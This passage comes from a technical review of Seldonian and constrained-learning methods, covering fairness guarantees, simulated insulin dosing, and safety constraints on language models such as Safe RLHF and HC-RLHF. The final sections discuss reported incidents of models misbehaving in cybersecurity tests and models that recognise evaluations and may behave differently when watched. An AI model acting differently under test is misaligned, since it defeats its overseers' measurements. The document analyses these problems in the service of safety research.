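| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Seldonian (t-test) | 0.03 |
| Seldonian with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Seldonian with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.00 |

The standard algorithms predicted grades that were too low for women and too high for men. Women evidently earned better grades than men with similar exam scores, and a model that uses only the scores can't account for this. The Seldonian models don't use the student's sex either, so the algorithm had to find weights for the nine exams that balance the errors between women and men. The squared error rose slightly as a result. Thomas and colleagues warn against the common misreading that their algorithm predicted every student's grades more accurately.

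The penalty with λ = 1 also met the limit. Thomas and colleagues argue that, judging by the error bars, the chance of exceeding 0.05 was more than 5%, and that a user could not have known beforehand to choose 1 rather than 0.1. Inside the Seldonian algorithm, a λ of 0.1 was harmless because the constraint limited the gap separately.

This experiment reveals less about δ than its size suggests. For each of the 43,303 students, the researchers trained a model on all the others, so any two training sets have all but one of their students in common, and the resulting models are nearly identical. In effect, the researchers tested each algorithm on a single training set, but estimating a failure rate requires many independent ones.

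### Against algorithms designed for fairness

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues added repeated trials and stronger competing methods. The task was to predict whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0. They enforced five fairness definitions in turn: the four-fifths rule, demographic parity (similar rates of positive predictions), equalised odds, and two definitions that each compare a single kind of error rate. They ran 250 trials with δ = 0.05 and tried several settings of Fairlearn and of Fairness Constraints, the covariance method.

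The Seldonian algorithm kept unfairness within the limit in all 250 trials. This is fairly strong evidence that it rarely fails, because if its true failure rate were above 1.2%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It needed a reasonable amount of data and lost no significant accuracy. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each produced unfair models under at least one of the five definitions.

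The competitors' results are harder to interpret. An algorithm that breaks one of the five definitions may still do well on the other four. An algorithm that aims exactly at the limit will also violate it about half the time, if only slightly, and a plot of failure rates doesn't distinguish these small violations from serious ones. Still, the comparison shows that a user who needs the limit to hold cannot rely on the default behaviour of these libraries.

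### Simulated insulin dosing

Before a meal, a person with type 1 diabetes can calculate an insulin dose with the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + (grams of carbohydrate in the meal) / CR.

A doctor chooses CF and CR for each patient and usually adjusts them every three to six months. With a blood sugar of 180, a target of 120, a CF of 30, a meal of 60 grams and a CR of 10, the dose is 2 + 6 = 8 units. Lowering CR to 8 raises the dose to 9.5 units. Too much insulin makes blood sugar fall too low, which can cause confusion, coma or death.

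Thomas and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could improve these two numbers using records of past days. They simulated a patient with software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. In the 2017 version, they scored a blood sugar reading of x, in millimoles per litre, as −(x − 6)²/5 if it was below 6 and −(x − 6)²/10 otherwise, so a reading of 4 scores −0.8 and a reading of 8 scores −0.4.

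A standard algorithm that maximises the average score will accept one new low blood sugar reading of 4 if this eliminates three high readings of 8. So it can make low blood sugar more common even though its objective penalises low readings twice as heavily as high ones. The Seldonian algorithm had the same objective plus a constraint that the penalty from low readings must not be higher than under the current settings.

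In 200 trials, the standard algorithm often returned settings that made low blood sugar more common. This never happened with the Seldonian algorithm, which kept the old settings until it had enough evidence for new ones. It could improve on the old settings with three to six months of data according to the 2017 preprint, or one to five months according to the 2019 paper.

Estimation error also caused harm, in addition to the trade-off between high and low readings. Some settings from the standard algorithm were worse than the old ones even by its own objective, because it chose the settings with the best estimate from limited data, which favours settings that did well by chance. More data would reduce this error, but not the harm from the trade-off.

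The standard algorithm was essentially the Seldonian one without the constraint, and it always changed the settings. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the constraint, but the standard algorithm is a weak baseline. A rule that changed the settings only after clear evidence of a better average score would have been a stronger one. The main results also come from one virtual adult.

The preprint's method also has practical limits. It chooses from a short list of candidate solutions supplied in advance, and it learns from days on which CF and CR varied at random, which a real patient might not want. Thomas and colleagues say that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

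### Learning from past decisions

RobinHood, which introduced typed fairness definitions, is an offline contextual bandit algorithm. It learns from records that show the result of the decision made, but not what other decisions would have led to. Metevier and colleagues (2019) tested it on a tutoring system, using data from their own user study; on loan approval, using the German credit records; and on predicting reoffending, using ProPublica's records. They report that it found fair policies in all three cases and performed competitively with other bandit algorithms.

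The tutoring study is probably the most realistic of the three. The other two datasets list an outcome for every person, so an experimenter can calculate the result of any decision, which a real lender cannot do for the applicants it turned down.

### Shifty under a changed population

The experiments so far judged each model on the population that supplied the training data. Giguere and colleagues changed the mix of groups after training. They used two datasets, each of which served as a complete population:

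- In US census records from 1994, a classifier predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The constraint compared Black and white people, while the mix of sexes changed.
- In the Brazilian student records, a classifier predicted whether the average grade would be above 3.0. The constraint compared women and men, while the mix of races changed.

Each experiment had 25 trials, with δ = 5% and training sets of various sizes. In the "known shift" experiments, Shifty received the exact new proportions. In the census data, for example, one sex's share fell from 32.4% to 15%. In the "unknown shift" experiments, Shifty received only intervals for the proportions, such as 16.2% to 66.1% for that group. The researchers then searched the intervals for the mix that made each trained model look as unfair as possible.

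The experiments compared Shifty with the ordinary Seldonian algorithms, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn. RFLearn is designed to promote fairness under covariate shift without data from deployment, but it offers no guarantee. After the shift, Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5% in every experiment. The ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the constraints on the original population but often broke them after the shift. The comparison with these algorithms is the most informative because they share Shifty's basic design but don't account for the change in proportions.

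The other three algorithms did much worse on the census data. Under the four-fifths rule, all three failed in every trial. Under demographic parity with a known shift, Fairness Constraints and RFLearn also failed in every trial. But they failed just as often before the shift, so these results are weak evidence of how well they handle a shift.

Some of these comparisons were also lopsided. Giguere and colleagues note that Fairlearn was not designed for the four-fifths (80%) rule and that Fairness Constraints was designed for neither constraint, and say they included both methods for illustration. Their remark about Fairness Constraints is odd, because the original paper on that method did aim at the four-fifths rule, though indirectly, through a covariance.

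A 100% failure rate can also result from small violations. The demographic parity constraint allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between the two races' rates of positive predictions. RFLearn's models exceeded this limit by 1.75 points on average, for a gap of about 6.75 points. A user who could accept 7 points might be satisfied with many of these models. The competitors sometimes did well on other constraints. Fairlearn was consistently fair under one of the error-rate definitions on the census data. On the student data, Fairlearn and RFLearn often had failure rates close to 5%, although they frequently exceeded 5% after the shift.

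### When Shifty returned nothing

On the census data with a known shift, Shifty needed only slightly more data than the ordinary Seldonian algorithms to return a model consistently. On the student data, it mostly returned No Solution Found for three of the five definitions. Giguere and colleagues attribute this to limits that were too strict, and note that every competitor exceeded the 5% failure rate on these constraints.

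The size of the shift probably contributed to the refusals. One racial group made up 0.6% of the students in training and 30% after the shift, so each of its members had a weight of about 50. With half of the 40,000 training records used for the safety test, the test contains about 120 members of that group. If sex and grades divided them evenly, each combination would have about 30 students and would represent 7.5% of the future population. The three definitions that caused most of the refusals all depend on error rates, so they require this finer division. In the census data, no one's weight was much above 1.

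An unknown shift made refusals more common in all experiments.

### How much 25 trials can show

With only 25 trials, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures even if the true failure rate in some setting were 11%. The table gives this limit on the failure rate for the other experiments, assuming that each trial is independent.

| Experiment | Trials | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures |
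|---|---|---|
| Simulated applicants, Hoeffding version | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Student classification | 250 | 1.2% |
| Insulin | 200 | 1.5% |
| Shifty, one setting | 25 | 11.3% |

The Shifty experiments are more convincing when their results are pooled. Two datasets, five definitions of fairness and two kinds of shift make 20 combinations. With 25 trials each, that is 500 trials at any one size of training set. A failure rate of 11% throughout would produce about 55 unfair models. No combination had a failure rate above 5%, so each produced at most one unfair model in its 25 trials, or at most 20 in all.

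However, settings in which a method often refuses to return a model add little to this evidence, because a trial without a model counts as safe. If Shifty returned a model in only 5 of 25 trials, and all five were fair, the data would still be compatible with up to 45% of returned models being unfair.

The experiments may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers drew training records with replacement from the same finite population on which they later tested the models. With 60,000 draws from 43,303 students, a training set contains about 75% of the students. This doesn't invalidate the safety test, since each draw is still independent, but overfitting lowers the measured accuracy less than it would if the models were tested on new students.

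### The two replications

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original Shifty code with small changes, which took 80 hours of computing. Their results were close to the published ones and supported Shifty's fairness guarantee, but they could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy.

According to the original paper's introduction, Shifty's models lose no accuracy given enough data, but its results section reports a minor loss. Buchner and colleagues also point out that Shifty and its competitors used different kinds of classifier and different training methods, which makes their accuracy hard to compare. If Shifty is less accurate, the cause could be the guarantee, the classifier or the optimiser.

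They also doubt that Shifty works with any model in practice, although it does in theory. The original code trains models only with CMA-ES, a search method that tries random variations of a model and moves towards the better ones. CMA-ES needs no gradients, but it takes more time, computing power and data than methods that use them.

Buchner and colleagues found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. The paper is also inconsistent about the intervals for the census data. Its text describes them as extending from each group's share a quarter of the way towards 0 and 1, but the printed intervals extend halfway. Even these wider intervals exclude the paper's own example of a known shift, in which a group's share is 15%, because the lower limit is 16.2%. A user who had supplied them would have had no guarantee for that shift.

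The second replication, by Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of “Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift”*, appeared as a "[¬Re]" article, the journal's label for a failed replication. Despite the label, two of the three claims from the original paper listed on their code page held up. Shifty never returned an unfair model, even with a new dataset and a different classifier, and its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of the other fairness algorithms. They did not find enough evidence for the third claim, that Shifty stops returning No Solution Found as the training set grows.

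The two teams agree more than the labels suggest. Both confirmed the guarantee, and a loss of about 3% fits both one team's support for "minor loss" and the other's doubts about "no loss". On the third claim, more data cannot prevent refusals if the candidate breaks the limit under some mix in the user's intervals. A poor search for candidates could also make refusals persist.

### The price of a guarantee

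A guarantee can lower accuracy, require more data or lead to more refusals. The accuracy figures in these experiments combine two losses. The first comes from the constraint itself and affects any safe model. When the most accurate line has a gap of 0.67 and the limit is 0.1, even somebody who knew the whole population would have to give up some accuracy to meet the limit. The second comes from having to prove safety, because the algorithm has fewer records for training and must aim inside the limit to pass the test. For example, the Seldonian model for student grades had a measured gap of 0.03 where 0.05 was allowed. Only the second loss shrinks as data accumulate.

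To measure how much performance is lost to the requirement for proof alone, one would compare a Seldonian model with a model of the same type that has the lowest possible loss within the true limit. Comparing it with an unconstrained model, or with one that breaks the constraint, overstates the drop in performance. Part of the 3% loss that Agafonov and colleagues found may therefore come from meeting the constraint, which many of the competing models did not do.

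Accuracy can also be a poor measure of usefulness. About 76% of the people in the census data earned $50,000 or less, so a classifier that always predicts a low income is right that often. It also satisfies demographic parity, because it never makes a positive prediction for either race. The accuracy scales on the paper's plots for this constraint are marked from 72% to 78%. A small difference in accuracy on these plots is weak evidence of whether a model can identify people with high incomes.

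The accuracy figures leave out refusals, because only returned models have an accuracy. Suppose an algorithm returns a model with 80% accuracy in 60% of runs, and the user otherwise keeps an old system with 70% accuracy. The reported accuracy is 80%, but the user can expect an average of 76%. This could be better or worse than a method that always returns a model with 81% accuracy, depending on how often that model would be unsafe and how much harm it would do.

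The insulin experiment is the clearest case for accepting refusals in exchange for a guarantee. The patient already has a treatment, so a refusal only delays a change by some months, whereas a bad change could be dangerous. The case is weaker for the student data under a large shift in racial mix, where Shifty often returned nothing. A university without an acceptable existing procedure would still need some way to decide whom to admit.

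## Safety constraints on language models

A language model can write almost any text, and nobody has a formula for harmful text. Researchers therefore train a second model to score harm, and they limit that score as a bank would limit a loan classifier's false-positive rate. The methods for enforcing the limit are mostly familiar, but the guarantees depend on the scoring model, whereas a bank can count its classifier's wrong decisions.

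### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it on example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y) such that

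Pr(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new model‖starting model).

The second term keeps the new model close to the starting one, since a model trained only to maximise reward tends to drift towards badly written answers that still score well.

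A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Annotators who must choose between these responses have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different annotators will weigh them differently.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

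The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model C(x, y), which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The safety labels also train the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

Dai and colleagues first state the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, they replace it with a limit on the average:

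g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where the user chooses d. Lagrangian training, which adjusts the penalty as it goes along, enforces this limit.

Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement. If 60% of a model's answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −2, the average cost is −0.2. The model meets the limit of d = 0 even though most of its answers are unsafe.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model, and ran three rounds of training. In each round they collected new human judgements and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round onwards, researchers also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave. According to human annotators, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's answers to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80%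 of the time for harmlessness.

Safe RLHF also tests seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The smallest and largest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the middle weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjustable penalty. Safe RLHF is thus a successful empirically safe method. However, the 2.45% rate was measured on one set of prompts, and no theorem bounds how often the procedure would produce a worse model.

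### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian safety test. The method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into candidate prompts and safety prompts.
2. Use the candidate prompts to train a language model for high reward, subject to a pessimistic limit on cost: average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.
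3. Let the trained model answer the safety prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute a t-test upper bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF), in which case the user may keep the starting model.

The factor K in step 2 is

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the number of answers per training step, n is the number of safety prompts and t is about 1.29 for the paper's δ of 0.1. The first term allows for the noise in small training batches and the second for the coming safety test.

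With the paper's 4,000 safety prompts and B = 128 (32 answers on each of four processors), K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the training constraint therefore requires an average cost 5 points below the limit. The safety test needs a margin of only 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 5-point margin allows for noise in the batches, so a candidate that meets the training constraint should pass the test easily.

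The printed algorithm compares the bound on average cost with 0 instead of τ. This is probably a mistake, since the paper subtracts τ in its definition of g. It makes no difference when τ is 0, but it would make the test too lenient for the negative values of τ in one of the experiments.

### Results on three small models

The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, openly available models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF shared the same reward and cost models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared their answers. The table gives the results for the two larger models. For Qwen2-1.5B, the paper gives no such figures and reports only that the trend was similar.

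| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overall on safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, overall on safety-related prompts | 35% | 45% | 20% |

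The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used 100 prompts. If the two Llama models were equally harmless, one would still lead by 46 to 29 or more about one time in fifteen. The lead in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to explain, because a stricter limit on cost cannot by itself make more helpful answers available. It probably comes from some other difference in training, such as the optimiser.

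The reward and cost models gave similar results. When both systems' answers counted as safe, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward in 70% of cases for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. On all three models, 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers counted as safe. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because HC-RLHF was trained to maximise reward and limit cost.

To test the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, a true failure rate of up to 9.5% is still plausible, just below the permitted 10%. The safety test never rejected a candidate, so the experiment also doesn't show what the test adds to pessimistic training.

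In a further experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was trained once with each method at each of five limits. HC-RLHF's models met all five limits. Safe RLHF's models met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF aims at the limit itself, so some misses are expected. A fairer comparison would have trained Safe RLHF towards a limit a few points stricter, then applied the same safety test that HC-RLHF uses. That procedure would also be a Seldonian algorithm, because the guarantee does not depend on how the candidate model was produced.

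### A learned cost model as the constraint function

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the average score that one cost model gives to answers on prompts like those sampled. How well this score measures harm depends on the cost model.

A limit of τ = 0 has no fixed meaning in HC-RLHF, because the cost model is trained only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 points to every score would leave the training loss unchanged. In a later experiment with Qwen2.5-3B by some of the same researchers, described below, the starting model's average cost was about 0. If the scores in the HC-RLHF experiments were similar, a limit of 0 required little more than being no worse than the starting model, which might also explain why every candidate passed. A constraint that compares the new model's cost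 with the starting model's would avoid this problem, because a shift in all the scores would cancel out.

Cost models also make mistakes, which can invalidate a guarantee. Dai and colleagues' final cost model correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Suppose a developer wants at most 2% of answers to be harmful, and the cost model flags four in five harmful answers and no harmless ones. On 4,000 safety prompts, it flags 64 answers, or 1.6%. With δ = 0.05, the t-test's upper bound is 1.9%, so the language model passes. But after correcting for the missed answers, the best estimate of the harmful rate is 2.0%, and the upper bound should be 2.4%.

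The developer could correct for this by tightening the limit to 1.6% if the cost model always missed exactly one in five harmful answers, but training can change that proportion because it removes the answers that the cost model flags. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are harmful, so the cost model flags 40% of all answers and misses 10%. If training reduces the flagged answers to 1% but not the missed ones, 11% of answers are still harmful, and the cost model now misses ten out of eleven of them. The safety test measures only the flagged 1%, so adding prompts would not reveal the problem.

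This is an extreme case, since training against flagged answers probably also removes many similar ones that the cost model misses. In the Safe RLHF experiments, human annotators confirmed a large fall in harmful answers, and new labels in each round could correct the cost model's errors. These are reasons to expect a good result, but they are not part of the theorem.

A developer who wants a guarantee about harm as people judge it could have people label the candidate's answers to the safety prompts. The cost model would then be used only to guide training, where its errors cannot invalidate the test. However, every candidate would need new labels, and these labels are uncertain when annotators disagree as often as they did in the Safe RLHF study.

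### Rare severe answers and determined users

A model can also meet a limit on average cost while a few of its answers are extremely harmful. If 99% of answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 400, the average is −0.95, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers from lowest to highest and does the same for the starting model. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher than the starting model's at any percentile.

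The training constraint is looser than this ideal. It adds up the improvements across percentiles and requires the total to reach a threshold κ, which is 10 in the experiments:

∫₀¹ max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

Q(q) is the cost at percentile q, where q is written as a fraction. Percentiles where the cost rises count as zero. If the cost falls by 11 points across the lower 99% of the distribution, the total is 10.9, and the constraint holds however bad the worst 1% becomes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their result about risk requires the total of these ignored rises to be zero, and say that it typically approaches zero by the end of training. The user can also give the worst percentiles more weight.

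The RAD paper reports training Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings. The cost model classed 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, 93% of Safe RLHF's, and between 88% and 97% of RAD's. The version that weights only the worst cases scored highest, but its answers were less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Two of the seven versions scored below Safe RLHF, although the paper describes RAD as consistently safer. On HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini preferred one tail-weighted version's answers in 28% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 20%. RAD uses Lagrangian training to pursue its constraint, so these results are evidence of empirical safety.

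The main obstacle to proving that severely harmful answers are rare is the amount of data required. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is severely harmful, a developer needs about 30,000 labelled answers, none of them severely harmful.

Even that proof would apply only to prompts like those in the sample. HC-RLHF's theorem assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, which the paper notes can fail when users rephrase requests to evade detection. Users can also repeat a prompt. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

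### A constraint on every training example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own limit and its own penalty weight λ, reviving in a different form Dai and colleagues' original aim of limiting every answer. When the whole dataset shares one weight, wide margins on easy examples can offset failures on hard ones. Separate weights keep the penalty growing on exactly those examples that still violate their limits.

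In the safety experiment, the probability the model gave to a refusal could not fall below a set minimum on any unsafe prompt or exceed a set maximum on any harmless one. Within these limits, training kept the model close to a helpful but unsafe version of Llama-7B. The table compares these per-prompt limits with a single limit on the average and with a fixed penalty. Lower values are better in both columns.

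| Constraint | Average violation in the worst 5% of test cases | Distance from the helpful model (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on every example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In another experiment, on ranking search results, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty did not remove the large violations. In a third, on choosing when to use software tools, limits on every example reduced the worst violations to 9.4, about half the 18 seen with a limit on the average. The paper reports that limits on every example also gave a lower average loss in all three tasks, but its figures for tool use show a slightly higher loss (7.5 against 7), though within the noise.

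With limits on every example, the safety model refused all the unsafe prompts in one held-out set, and its score on a standard helpfulness test fell by 5%. Other methods' scores fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. On a second set of prompts, the cost model from Safe RLHF classed only 96% of the safety model's answers as harmless.

Some examples have wrong labels or limits that are too hard to satisfy, so Hounie and colleagues let training loosen individual limits, with a penalty of β times the square of the loosening. A lower β keeps the model closer to the helpful version but makes it less safe. The share of harmless answers on the second set was 77% at β = 20 and 60% at β = 10.

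"Every example" means every training example. A new prompt has no penalty weight of its own, and Hounie and colleagues leave finite-sample bounds to later work. Their method could still produce the candidate solution in a Seldonian algorithm. The safety test would then bound the share of new prompts on which the model exceeds its limit, which is closer to what most users want than a bound on average cost.

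### Limits on a model that stays fixed

Some methods change how a language model chooses its words without retraining it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. Conformal policy control, another such method, bounds average harm but needs a second model that is already safe.

Other work measures safety without enforcing it. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. It uses Clopper–Pearson limits, the exact binomial limits also used in safety tests.

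The main contribution is a lower bound on the probability of harm that remains useful when harmful answers are very rare. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and it assigns a probability to every branch. Suppose a branch has a probability of one in 10,000 and answers on it are harmful half the time. The total probability of harm is then at least one in 20,000, but a few thousand ordinary samples would probably include no harmful answers from that branch. The algorithm uses the model's internal features to find such branches. A lower bound can prove that a model exceeds a limit on harm, but not that it stays within the limit, because the algorithm may have missed other harmful branches.

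Both Safe RLHF and these bounds concern single answers. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need much stricter limits on each step. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, a 100-step task has an almost 10% chance of causing harm.

### What developers report

Developers of the most capable models publish test results and risk assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". Anthropic had raised its estimate after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

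Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on a chain of claims, one of which is that undiscovered severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". The supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, and tests of the current models.

Such a rating has no δ, and outsiders can't check it as they can a confidence bound. It does address dangers that a held-out test would miss, such as abilities that a model hides. Attaching a precise probability to such an argument would probably suggest more certainty than anyone has. The argument is a case for empirical safety, supported by expert judgement.

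### Models that recognise a test

Held-out tests rely on a model behaving the same way in tests and in use, which it may not do if it can recognise a test. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and several properties that make such systems possible to monitor are weakening. Suppose a model causes harm in 0.1% of cases when it believes it is being tested and in 5% of cases otherwise. If it recognises 90% of test cases and never mistakes real use for a test, the measured rate of harm is about 0.6%, while the rate in use is 5%.

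A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the measured rates for this effect.

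A model that behaves differently in tests than in real use is showing a form of distribution shift. It can tell the two apart only if something in its input differs, such as an unusually neat scenario or a file name that reveals the test. If the safety prompts were a random sample of real requests, presented in exactly the same way, the model could not distinguish them, and its average behaviour would have to be the same in both settings. A developer can come close to this for a chatbot by replaying real conversations. For an agent that can transfer money or delete files, a realistic test must also reproduce the consequences of its actions, and running the test on live systems would allow the harm that testing is supposed to prevent.
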